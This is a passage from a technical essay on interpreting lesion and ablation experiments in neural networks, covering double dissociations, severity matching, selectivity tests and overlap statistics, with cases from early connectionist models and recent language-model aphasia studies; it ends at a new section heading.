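An alternative is to match the lesions on the sum of the two target deficits. Any double dissociation between them is then a crossover, because the lesion that harms one task more must harm the other less. For example, one lesion might lower the arithmetic score by 30 points and the grammar score by 10, while another lowers them by 15 and 25, for a total of 40 each. This method requires no third task, but both deficits must be on a common scale. Adding accuracy on arithmetic to log-probability on grammar would make the match depend on an arbitrary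 choice of units.

### Double dissociations in small networks

Psychologists ran into these problems in the 1990s, when they lesioned small networks to simulate brain damage. The best-known example is David Plaut's 1995 paper on double dissociation without modularity. It concerned a reading disorder in which patients may read "forest" as "tree". One patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. A difference in severity cannot explain this crossover, because each patient did better than the other on one type of word.

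Plaut lesioned a network that had learned to read 40 words by mapping spelling to meaning and then meaning to sound. It had 98 units for features of meaning and a loop of "clean-up" units that corrected an approximate meaning. Removing forward connections on the path from spelling to meaning mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so the loop helped them more and they depended less on the forward connections.

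Both parts of the network handled both abstract and concrete words, so neither was a module for one kind. Some random lesions at either site even produced the opposite deficit. But the two parts contributed differently, and lesions to them had different effects on average. Plaut's result is therefore a reason to be careful about how we label the parts, but it does not show that damage to a uniform system can produce a double dissociation. Bullinaria sees no conflict between Plaut's simulations and his own, only a disagreement about whether the two lesion sites should be called "modules".

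Bullinaria and Nick Chater looked for double dissociations in more uniform networks, also in 1995. Their networks learned a large set of items that followed a rule and a smaller set of exceptions. The exceptions failed before the rule-following items in much the same way whether they removed units, removed connections, shrank the weights or added noise to the weights. In small networks, some lesions produced the opposite pattern and so completed a double dissociation. These reversals disappeared as they added hidden units (the units between input and output), leaving only the single dissociation.

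Bullinaria explains the effect of size by comparing what one hidden unit contributes to an output unit with the total input that the output unit receives:

C = contribution of one hidden unit / total contribution of all of them

A single hidden unit's contribution can exceed the total because some contributions are positive and others negative. If two units contribute +5 and −4.5, the total is 0.5, but removing the first changes it to −4.5 and removing the second changes it to +5. Many contributions were larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units, so each unit could behave like a small module for particular items, but very few were in a network with 100. Bullinaria concludes that avoiding these single-unit effects can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units needed to learn the task.

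Today's language models have far more units than these networks, but they can still have the same problem. Ji and colleagues found that performance can depend on a tiny set of neurons. Measuring how much results vary between random lesions of the same size is a better check than counting units.

A large, uniform network can still produce a reversal if the two sets of items differ in more than one respect. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on rule-following items and exceptions, with the common items of each kind appearing 20 times as often as the rare ones. The network learned the common exceptions faster than the rare rule-following items. When he gradually shrank all the weights, the curves for these two groups crossed, so which group did better depended on the severity of the damage. He reports that, with suitable frequencies, damage spread across the whole network can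 produce even a strong double dissociation. An experimenter comparing rule-following items with exceptions therefore has to match how often each occurred in training.

A lesion comparison can mislead if the network was trained on some items more often than others. In Virginia Marchman's 1993 model of English past tenses, irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones, which seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. But Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, and Bullinaria attributes their survival to this difference in frequency.

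Alzheimer's disease seemed to be a real case of crossing curves. In *Testing a computational account of category-specific deficits*, Perry (1999) describes evidence that people with mild symptoms sometimes have more trouble naming artefacts, such as tools, while people with severe symptoms almost always have more trouble naming natural things, such as animals. In *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage*, Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998) built a network that produced deficits for particular categories after either localised or widespread damage.

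They explain the reversal by how features cluster. Many animal features occur together, since something with fur usually also has eyes and legs. After mild damage, the surviving features in a cluster can compensate for a missing one. After severe damage, the whole cluster fails and many animals become hard to tell apart. Artefacts rely more on individual features, such as the blade of a saw, so the network loses artefacts one by one from the start.

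Perry found that the network could not handle new examples or a training set of realistic size, that small changes to its design affected the results, and that its learning method was inconsistent with the main factors thought to organise semantic knowledge. Perry concluded that the network's results might be specific to that model. This weakens the case that clusters of features explain the patients' symptoms, but it does not affect the earlier argument that one system can produce a reversal between mild and severe damage.

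### A semantic memory model with two training sets

A sweep shows the effect of the amount of damage, but the type of damage and the training data may also matter. Guest and colleagues tested both in a model of semantic memory, the general knowledge of what things are. In the model, groups of units for names, visual features and verbal descriptions connect to a central hub.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used the model to explain a difference between two groups of patients. People with semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge about the world, tend to have similar difficulty with all categories, whereas people who have had herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, often have more difficulty with living things. Cutting random connections in the model impaired its performance on animals and artefacts equally, while adding noise to the weights impaired its performance on animals more.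 Lambon Ralph and colleagues therefore proposed that the two diseases cause different types of damage to the same system.

Guest and colleagues rebuilt the model with two training sets, neither of which Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used. One came with published software for the model, and the other followed a template from an earlier paper about it. Each contained 48 items from six categories, with 216 possible features per item. In both sets, animals had more features than artefacts and resembled other animals more than they resembled artefacts.

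Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each set. To test naming, they switched on an item's visual features, let activity circulate and took the most active name unit as the answer if it passed a threshold. Before damage, the networks named items at ceiling. The researchers then applied four types of damage, each at 20 or more severities, with ten lesions per network at every severity. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the area between the two naming curves. Positive values mean that damage impaired artefact naming less, and negative values mean that it impaired animal naming less.

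| Type of damage | Software training set | Template training set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Adding noise to weights | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Removing hub units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Shrinking weights | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

The software set reproduced the published result. Cutting connections did not reliably impair one category more than the other, and noise impaired animals much more than artefacts. With the template set, noise still impaired animals more, but the other three types of damage impaired artefacts more. The architecture and the damage were the same, so the training patterns had changed the direction of the dissociation.

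Guest and colleagues checked whether their template set was unusual by making 19 more from the same template. Averaged over all 20 sets, cutting connections still favoured animals (−0.012, standard deviation (SD) 0.006) and noise still favoured artefacts (+0.039, SD 0.019). The averages for removing units and shrinking weights were within one SD of zero. The reversals for those two types of damage therefore seem to depend on the particular patterns drawn from the template, whereas the reversal for cutting connections is more general. Training the networks for longer, or at different speeds, did not change the results for the original template set.

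The experiment also shows that intact performance can be a poor guide to robustness. With the template set, animals were the category that survived better when connections were cut, even though the intact networks' output for animals was slightly further from the correct pattern than with the software set. The error on names alone and the distance between the internal states in which the network settled for different items predicted robustness equally poorly, and only the sweeps showed which category was more robust.

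The important difference was the number of features. Animals had about 42 features each in the software set and 36 in the template set, while artefacts differed by only one or two. Raising the number for animals in template-based patterns to about 42 reproduced the software results. Guest and colleagues conclude that having more features and being easily confused with other items have opposite effects on how well an item survives cut connections. Animals and artefacts were therefore equally impaired in the software set because the two effects balanced, and a modest change in the data was enough to upset that balance.

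The template networks also pose a problem for reading a double dissociation as evidence of separate parts. Cutting connections spared animals and adding noise spared artefacts, although both types of damage were spread at random over the same connections. If these opposite gaps occur at the same average naming accuracy, they form a crossover, for the arithmetical reason given above. The areas alone do not show whether they do, because the curves use a different severity scale for each type of damage. But the result supports Chater and Ganis's objection that one number cannot describe how badly a network is damaged. Experimenters who compare two targeted lesions should use the same type of damage for both.

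The type of damage does not always matter. In the network that makes coffee and tea, Guest and colleagues found the same pattern after adding noise to the activity or the weights, cutting connections, or removing units, but not after shrinking the weights. Mild damage mostly made the network leave out or insert whole subtasks, such as adding sugar, whereas severe damage disrupted the steps within them. Guest and colleagues suggest that the type of damage matters when performance depends on statistical regularities in the training patterns, which would include most of what a language model does.

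### Aphasia-like lesions in language models

In 2026, three groups used lesions to compare language models with the human brain. Two of them tried to reproduce aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, the broader of these two studies, zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time. It covered five models of about a billion parameters and seven types of matrix, four in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward (MLP) layers. Another language model checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as repetition, invented words and missing grammatical words.

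Lesions in early layers tended to produce symptoms involving meaning and grammar, while false starts and distorted words were most common after lesions about 60% of the way through. Lesions in the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. Attention and feed-forward lesions also differed. Feed-forward lesions more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, and the two average symptom profiles were 3.73 percentage points apart. (This is a distance across all 21 symptoms together, not a difference in any one of them.)

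In the sweep, moving from one severity to the next typically shifted the profile by 3.68 points, so the difference between attention and feed-forward lesions was about as large as the effect of removing another quarter of the weights. An unnoticed difference in severity could therefore produce a contrast of this size. The difference between lesion types rose to 8.05 points when the lesions removed the whole matrix. At 25% severity, the symptoms generally associated with feed-forward lesions did not show the usual excess in two of the three model families.

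Lesion size may confound comparisons between matrices, because removing the same share of two matrices removes different numbers of weights when the matrices differ in size. In the first 13 layers of one model, Gemma, the attention key matrices contain 3.8 million weights and the feed-forward gate matrices contain 103.5 million. A complete lesion of the gate matrices therefore removes 27 times as many weights as a complete lesion of the key matrices.

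The researchers compared both lesions with random ones that removed the same number of weights:

| Lesion in Gemma | Weights removed | Mean response length, targeted lesion | Mean response length, random lesions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention (key) | 3.8 million | 2.9 | 27.3 |
| Feed-forward (gate) | 103.5 million | 1.0 | 36.3 |

The intact model's responses had a mean length of 27.4. The targeted lesions reduced them to almost nothing, but the random lesions did not shorten them, so the number of weights lesioned cannot explain the shortening. However, the random lesions did far less damage than the targeted ones, and the comparison does not show whether attention and feed-forward lesions would differ if they were equally damaging.

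The researchers paired each feed-forward lesion with the attention lesion that had the most similar visible effects. With response length matched, the profiles were still 3.25 points apart, and with both length and number of symptoms matched, they were 4.22 points apart. Shorter answers or more symptoms alone are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

The matches were loose, however. Each feed-forward lesion had only four possible partners, because both lesions in a pair had to share the same model, layer and severity. The paired lesions differed in response length by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. Allowing the severity to vary, so that a light feed-forward lesion could pair with a heavy attention lesion, would have given closer matches. Visible symptoms can also be a poor guide to the damage. After the complete gate lesion, Gemma produced only punctuation, which the symptom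 checklist describes badly because it looks for wrong words and the responses contained no words.

A further check in two of the models let severity vary. The researchers matched 96 pairs of lesions by how much they changed both the next-word predictions and the network's final internal state. The matches were close, and the profiles in a typical pair were 27.2 points apart. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.73 points, which is for averages over hundreds of lesions, where chance differences largely cancel. Each profile in a pair is based on 20 prompts, so one changed response can move a symptom's rate by five points. Pairs of two attention lesions, matched in the same way, might also be far apart. Comparing them would show how much of the 27.2 points is due to the difference between attention and feed-forward layers.

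The controls make it less likely that a difference in severity is the only explanation, but they do not rule it out. The researchers acknowledge that they have not matched the lesions by their effects on complete responses, or on activity in every layer, across all the models and severities. The difference between attention and feed-forward lesions is also of little use for identifying a single lesion. A classifier that had to tell the two types apart in a model it had not seen was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

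In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to produce Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They trained copies of a model on transcripts from patients with each kind and ranked the units by how much they contributed to the training. They then lesioned the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of units in the original model by overwriting their weights with random values.

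Wang and colleagues compared OLMo, an ordinary language model, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE contains 64 alternative MLP blocks and uses eight of them for each word. Scores on a clinical language test fell steadily as the lesions grew, and fell further after targeted lesions than after random ones of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion did more harm, and the gap was widest at 2%. They take this as a sign that OLMoE separates the two functions more clearly.

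The curves do not support that conclusion, because they show only the total test score. A lesion that lowers the total more than another is more damaging, but the total does not show which abilities it has damaged. Equal totals in OLMo also do not show that the two lesions had the same effect, since one could have impaired speech and the other comprehension. The test has separate sections for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so Wang and colleagues could use the curves to find Broca and Wernicke lesions with equal totals and then compare the section scores. Their direct evidence for different symptoms is mainly sample answers to the question "How are you today?"

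The intact models also scored between 93.97 and 94.82, barely above the clinical cut-off for aphasia of 93.8. Almost any damage would therefore count as aphasia by this test, including damage that had little to do with language.

The problem of severity is most extreme in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Cui and colleagues used the internal activity of six language models to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They then zeroed either the 1% of weights that mattered most across the three languages, which they call the core, or the 1% that mattered distinctively for one language. Lesioning the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. The language-specific lesions had smaller effects,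 mostly on predictions for native speakers of the lesioned language. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models, and perhaps the brain, combine a shared system with smaller specialised ones.

But lesioning the core also destroyed the model's language ability. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 150,000 words and word fragments would have given a perplexity of only about 150,000. A network this damaged will probably be bad at predicting anything, including brain activity, whatever the removed weights used to do. Cui and colleagues compared the lesion with a random one, but that controls for removing weights, not for a collapse of this size.

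Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and name the two missing controls: varying the percentage of weights removed, and comparing lesions that cause the same loss of language performance. Testing a range of lesion sizes would provide both. They could reduce the core lesion until perplexity was no higher than after a language-specific lesion, and then compare the effects on the three groups of listeners. If the smaller core lesion still weakened the predictions for all three groups about equally, while the language-specific lesions mainly affected one group, severity could no longer explain the difference.

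## Testing whether the damage is selective

When a study makes a separate lesion for each of several tasks, the results form a table of deficits, with a row for each lesion and a column for each task tested. The diagonal entries show how much each lesion damages the task it was made for. A lesion is selective if this damage is greater than the lesion's overall strength and the task's fragility would predict, so testing for selectivity requires the whole table.

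### Reading the table in two directions

One row of these invented deficits, in percentage points, would look like good evidence that a network has special units for task A:

| Units disabled | Task A | Task B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen for A | 30 | 10 |
| Chosen for B | 25 | 8 |

Comparing along a row holds the lesion fixed, so lesion strength can't explain the result, but a difference in difficulty can. Lesioning A's units harms task A three times as much as task B, and lesioning B's units also harms A about three times as much as B. Both lesions look selective for A, probably because A is more fragile. A study that made only the first lesion would appear to show a single dissociation.

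Comparing down a column holds the task fixed, so differences in damage can't come from task difficulty, but they can still come from lesion strength. Ablating A's units damages A more than ablating B's units does (30 points against 25), as expected if A's units are especially important to A. But it also damages B more (10 points against 8), so it may just be the stronger lesion.

The interaction uses all four numbers:

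interaction = (30 − 10) − (25 − 8) = 3

Working down the columns gives the same answer, (30 − 25) − (10 − 8) = 3. The subtraction cancels any extra points that one lesion takes off every task equally, or that one task loses equally after every lesion. The lesion that lowered A's score by 30 points therefore shows only 3 points of selectivity.

A large interaction can also mislead. In the invented example described earlier, the arithmetic lesion caused deficits of 28 points in arithmetic and 5 in grammar, and the grammar lesion caused deficits of 33 and 41, so the interaction is 31 points. A single shared resource could still explain these deficits, because the grammar lesion did more damage to both tasks. It is therefore also worth checking whether every diagonal deficit is the largest in its column, which would show a crossover.

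### Differences and ratios

The interaction treats fragility as a fixed number of extra points. Fragility may instead multiply the damage, so that A loses three times as much as B after any lesion, light or heavy. In that case the experimenter should compare ratios:

(30 / 10) / (25 / 8) = 3 / 3.125 = 0.96

A value above 1 would mean that the lesions disproportionately damage their own source tasks. On this scale the value is very slightly below 1, so the 3-point interaction depends entirely on the choice of scale.

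The choice between the ratio and the interaction can matter much more. Suppose ablating A's units lowers the score on A by 40 points and on B by 10, while ablating B's units lowers the score on A by 20 points and on B by 5. The first lesion is twice as strong as the second on both tasks, so the ratio is 1. But the interaction is 15 points, which a reader could easily mistake for selectivity.

Ratios are unstable when deficits are small. If chance moves a deficit from 1 point to 2, the ratio doubles or halves, and if a lesion improves a score, the ratio is meaningless. An experimenter who can't defend one scale in advance should report both, although a crossover holds on either scale.

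### Shuffling the task labels

Random variation will make some diagonals look large, so the table needs a significance test. One option is to shuffle the labels that say which lesion belongs to which task:

1. Calculate the average deficit on the diagonal minus the average deficit elsewhere.
2. Pair the lesions with the tasks in a different way, and calculate the same difference with the new pairs as the diagonal.
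3. Repeat this for every possible pairing, and find the share of pairings that give a difference at least as large as the true one.

Every pairing takes one entry from each row and one from each column. Strong lesions and fragile tasks therefore contribute the same amount to every pairing, and only the interaction differs between pairings. If fragility multiplies the damage, the experimenter can run the same test on the logarithms of the deficits.

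Small tables limit this test because they have few pairings. Two tasks allow only two pairings, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5, which makes the test useless for the classic study of two lesions and two tasks. Three tasks allow six pairings, for a minimum of 0.167, and four allow 24, for a minimum of 0.042.

With two tasks, the experimenter can instead pool the units chosen for A and for B, divide them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, ablate each set and calculate the interaction on fresh examples. Units chosen for both tasks stay in both sets. If the original division gives a larger interaction than nearly all of the random ones, it matters which units came from which task. All the sets come from the same pool, so units that are important for everything give the original division no advantage on average.

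When two tasks are closely related, such as easy and hard versions of the same exam, swapping their labels barely changes the result, so the p-value from the test on whole tables will be too high. The experimenter can merge such tasks or shuffle the labels of whole families of tasks.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani made full tables for five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of units, then kept the units selected in at least half of the examples. They zeroed this set and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

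Their measure of importance compares the selected units with a random set from outside the selection, matched in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy after the random lesion − accuracy after the selected lesion) / intact accuracy

Their measure of selectivity compares the selected units with those of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = deficit on a task from its own units − average deficit on that task from the other tasks' units

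The gap compares lesions down a column, so for a single task it doesn't control for lesion strength. Averaging the gaps over all six tasks does, at least when a lesion's strength adds the same amount to its damage on every task, because each lesion counts equally as an "own" lesion and as an "other" one. In the invented table for A and B, the gaps are 5 and −2, and their average of 1.5 is half the interaction.

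Li and Subramani scored the units in two ways. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several steps between an input and its altered twin, while relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal designed to pass importance back more faithfully from layer to layer. These are the averages over tasks and models, with the gaps in percentage points:

| Units | Scoring method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
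|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The selections with the highest necessity had the lowest specificity gap, so necessity does not indicate selectivity. The 5.4-point gap averages very different results from five models. It was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three. For neurons, the gap was at least 17.5 points in every model with either method.

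Part of the result for heads and blocks may be a floor effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the selection for addition contained 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and the selections for the other tasks contained nearly as many. A model that has lost almost all its MLP blocks probably can't do any of the tasks, and if every lesion reduces accuracy to the floor, the gap must be close to zero. The addition selection also leaves only two MLP blocks for the random control, so the control can't match it by type. When Li and Subramani took the top 1% of units instead of the top 10%, the result changed for one task, addition, whose lesion was specific in most models.

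The neuron lesions have a different weakness, which is that they varied widely in size. In Gemma 2 2B, integrated gradients selected about 170 neurons for the hard science questions and almost 6,900 for the colour questions. A positive gap for the science lesion would be impressive, because it would mean the lesion did more damage than others averaging about 2,600 neurons. The colour lesion was over five times the average size of the lesions it was compared with, so some of its gap may be due to size. The gap averaged over all tasks is safer to rely on than the gap for either task.

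The neurons were also far from exclusive to their tasks. In the same model, removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on the colour and science tasks by 55% to 72% relative to intact accuracy, but removing another task's neurons still reduced it by 26% to 31%. Larger lesions were less selective, and removing the top 30% of neurons for each example shrank the average gaps to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

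Two tasks broke the general pattern. In one, the name task, removing the selected neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma 2 2B, using features from an auxiliary network instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features shared by most name-task sentences did no harm, while removing each sentence's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that identify the name vary between sentences. A task can therefore show no deficit after ablation because the units it depends on differ from one example to the next.

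Addition was the exception for heads and blocks. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the units that both tasks used from those that only one used, keeping only units selected for every example. Removing the units exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive units damaged other tasks about as much as the task that used them, or more. The average gap was therefore near zero even though the addition lesion was clearly selective.

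The deficits hardly changed when they repeated the experiment with mean ablation. Across all pairs of lesion and task, the two sets of deficits correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. But they computed each mean from altered inputs of the *target* task, so the same lesion inserted different values on each task. Lesions can still be compared on a single task, down a column, but a comparison across tasks, along a row, no longer holds the lesion fixed. The task-specific means may also explain why the neuron gaps grew, since neurons chosen for addition may stay close to their average on science questions.

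Li and Subramani don't think shared units necessarily mean the method has failed. A model may learn general tools, such as looking up a word or linking two items, and apply them to many tasks, which could help it generalise. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three heads selected for all six tasks directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the name task. Such a head would fail any test of selectivity, but it is still useful to know what it does.

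Two tasks can share most of their components without sharing an algorithm. The components selected for addition and for science questions overlap heavily, yet nobody would expect those two tasks to use the same algorithm. One study inferred a shared algorithm after finding that two tasks had 78% of their attention heads in common. To support that kind of inference, a study would have to show that related tasks share more components than unrelated tasks do.

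### How often dissociations arise by chance

Two lesions with opposite effects are weak evidence of selective damage if similar pairs are easy to find. Juola and Plunkett trained a small network to form plurals and past tenses, then lesioned it 1,065 times, each time cutting a random 3% of the connections. They plotted scores on one class of words against scores on another and looked for lesions in opposite corners of the graph, which together make a double dissociation. Such pairs were easy to find in every comparison except regular against irregular verbs, where one corner was nearly empty.

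They did not count the pairs, but a rough calculation shows how common such pairs can be. Suppose the difference between two scores is normally distributed across lesions, and a lesion counts as a dissociation when its difference is more than two standard deviations from the average. About 2.3% of lesions would then qualify in each direction, or 24 out of 1,065. An experimenter who searched for pairs afterwards could choose from 24 × 24 = 576 pairs. If the experimenter instead picked two lesions in advance and predicted the direction of each, the chance of both predictions being right would be about 1 in 1,900.

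Small test sets make the problem worse. The network got only 20 of its 26 irregular plurals right before the lesions, so each additional error lowered its relative score by 5 points. Some of the extreme results on irregular nouns probably depend on only three or four words.

Lesions can also produce opposite deficits very often, for reasons that have nothing to do with chance. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained 20 small networks to copy a string of eight bits, except that they had to flip the last three bits when the first four were all 0 or all 1. They then ablated each of the 16 hidden units in turn. The table shows the average number of units per network that had each effect:

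| Effect of removing one unit | Number of units |
|---|---:|
| No errors | 2.55 |
| Similar error rates on both kinds of string (within 10 points) | 4.75 |
| More errors on the exceptions | 4.75 |
| More errors on ordinary strings | 3.90 |

More than half of the units showed a dissociation in one direction or the other. Given these averages, two units drawn at random from a network would form a double dissociation about 15% of the time.

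This isn't a false-positive rate, however, because the units had specialised. In the network that Medler and colleagues describe in detail, the three units whose loss mainly affected the exceptions had learned to detect the exceptional patterns, and most of the others had learned to represent single bits. Removing units with no recognisable role caused no substantial deficit. Medler and colleagues conclude that a network needs some learned specialisation to show a double dissociation.

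But they also found that a clean dissociation can be misleading about what a unit does. A second network classified logical arguments. Removing one hidden unit made it fail only on "if … then" arguments, and removing another made it fail only on "not both … and" arguments. The first unit responded to both kinds, but an experimenter with only the lesion results would have labelled it an "if … then" unit. The lesion may correctly show what the network needed, since a unit can respond to something without being needed for it, but the label would still be wrong about what the unit detects.

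The same point is clearer in a computer chip, because engineers already know what its parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a classic processor. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found that some were necessary for one video game but not for others. Yet no transistor is specific to a particular game, since each performs a simple operation that any program might use. These dissociations were perfectly repeatable, so no significance test would have rejected them. Testing the same lesions on many more programs would have helped, because a transistor that is necessary for only one of three games is probably necessary for other software too.

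At the other extreme, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, found almost no double dissociations. Jia used the internal activity of language models to predict recordings of brain activity, then removed candidate mechanisms from the model's activity to see which predictions got worse. Removing a mechanism appeared to matter in 2,710 of 4,320 comparisons, but only 1 of 300 tests for a double dissociation passed. If each test had a false-positive rate of 1%, three would be expected to pass by chance. Jia attributes all the apparent matches between models and brains to the controls, which included random features and features shifted in time. The rate of double dissociations doesn't carry over to ablation studies, because the experiment removed information from a prediction rather than disabling units in a working network. But the result does show that a study can find many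 single effects and still find almost none of the matching pairs that a double dissociation requires.

Because rates can be as different as 15% and 0.3%, an experimenter has to measure the rate in the network under study to judge how surprising a double dissociation is. The experimenter can draw many pairs of random lesions, apply the same criterion to each pair, and count how many pass.

### How much two lesions overlap

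Another way to ask whether two tasks have separate units is to count how many units their lesions share. Random lesions share some as well. If the lesions contain |L₁| and |L₂| of the network's N units, each unit in the first has a probability of |L₂|/N of being in the second, so the expected number in common is

|L₁| × |L₂| / N

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used this formula in a study of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then searched 11 language models for sets of attention heads whose removal made the model's answer resemble Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, the two lesions for the sandwich task contained 146 and 188 heads. They shared 70 heads, compared with about 23 (146 × 188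 / 1,200) expected by chance.

Both searches succeeded in 13 combinations of model and task. Across these combinations, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. The researchers tested each pair of lesions with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random sets of the same sizes would share at least as many heads. The overlap was significant at the 0.01 level in 11 of the 13 pairs. The researchers conclude that the circuits for the two kinds of breakdown are entangled.

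The totals depend heavily on one pair. In Qwen3.5-4B, the lesions for the sandwich task contained 372 and 228 of the model's 896 heads and shared 220, so the smaller lesion lay almost entirely inside the larger one. This is only 2.3 times the 95 shared heads expected by chance, because lesions this large would overlap a lot anyway. Without this pair, the total is 297 shared heads against 70 expected, more than four times chance. When a lesion is very small, even complete overlap can easily occur by chance. One Wernicke lesion consisted of a single head, which was also in a Broca lesion of 578 heads. This would have happened by chance 56% of the time.

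Some of the overlap came from how the search ordered tied heads. Many heads had no effect on the classifier's score when removed alone, so they tied in the rankings, and the program added them in the same order for both lesions. When the heads that tied in both rankings are left out, the total falls to 383 shared heads, compared with 156 expected, and the overlap is still significant in 9 of the 13 pairs.

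The lesions may have general damage in common rather than anything specific to aphasia. Removing a head that made an answer more like Broca's aphasia usually made it more like Wernicke's too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. The search chose each lesion by its effect on a single answer, and Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 scored answers to other questions. Yet the lesioned models got far fewer short questions right than the intact ones (a median of 4 out of 15, down from 8.5).

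The formula also assumes that every unit was equally likely to be chosen, which can be badly wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani's addition lesion had about 24 units and shared about 20 of them with each of the other tasks' lesions. If units were chosen at random from the model's 234 heads and MLP blocks, the expected overlap would be only 2 or 3. But nearly all the selected units were MLP blocks. The addition lesion contained 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and the others contained about 21 on average, and two random sets of those sizes would share 24 × 21 / 26, or about 19. The overlap is therefore almost exactly what chance predicts given the scoring method's strong bias towards MLP blocks, and it doesn't show that the tasks depend on the same particular blocks.

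A small overlap between lesions also does not mean that the tasks use separate mechanisms. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. If each task also had one small part of its own, lesions confined to those parts would share no units and would produce a perfect double dissociation. A search for the units that best separate two tasks is likely to find those parts.

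### Networks with built-in modules

All these measures would be easier to trust if researchers could test them on a network whose divisions they already knew. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons. Each module saw a picture of a different digit, and the network had to report one of the two digits, depending on whether both were odd or both even. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit.

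They varied the share p of the possible connections between the modules that the network actually had. The standard measure of structural separation for such a network is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which runs from 0 when the modules are fully connected to 0.5 when they are completely separate. They compared this with three measures of specialisation. One trained a new classifier to read each digit from a module's activity, one measured the effect of ablating a module, and one measured how a module's activity changed when only one of the digits changed.

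The three measures broadly agreed, which is encouraging for ablation. But they all showed only weak specialisation until the modules were almost completely separate, even at values of Q above 0.4. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to 11% of the possible connections, or about 70 of the 625 in each direction. Knowing where the modules are is therefore not enough to predict a lesion's effect. If ablating a module harms both tasks, the measure may be correct and the module may serve both.

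Béna and Goodman's ablation measure also differs from the usual one. They froze the network, trained a new classifier to identify the digits from both modules together, and then removed one module's activity. This tests what a new classifier can extract from a module, which may be more than the original network used. The agreement between the measures supports using ablation to locate information, but it is weaker evidence about deficits in the network's own answers.

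Specialisation depended on training conditions as well as wiring. It was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, because recognising one then helped with the other. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both digits alone. Specialisation also changed from moment to moment. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so whether an experimenter found a selective deficit could depend on when the lesion took effect. Timing also mattered in the aphasia study. Restoring the heads while the model processed the prompt removed the intended symptoms for 53 of the 54 lesions that had produced them, even though the heads stayed disabled while the model generated the answer.

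All three measures missed one kind of specialisation. When each module had its own output and the more confident one decided the answer, a single module often took over the decisions and the other supplied it with context. The deciding module could then recognise both digits, so it appeared less specialised. A table of deficits can miss specialisation in the same way, because its columns are the tasks that the experimenter chose. A network that divides its work in a way that doesn't match those tasks can look undivided, however carefully the experimenter measures each deficit.

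## A four-domain dissociation in large language models, control by control

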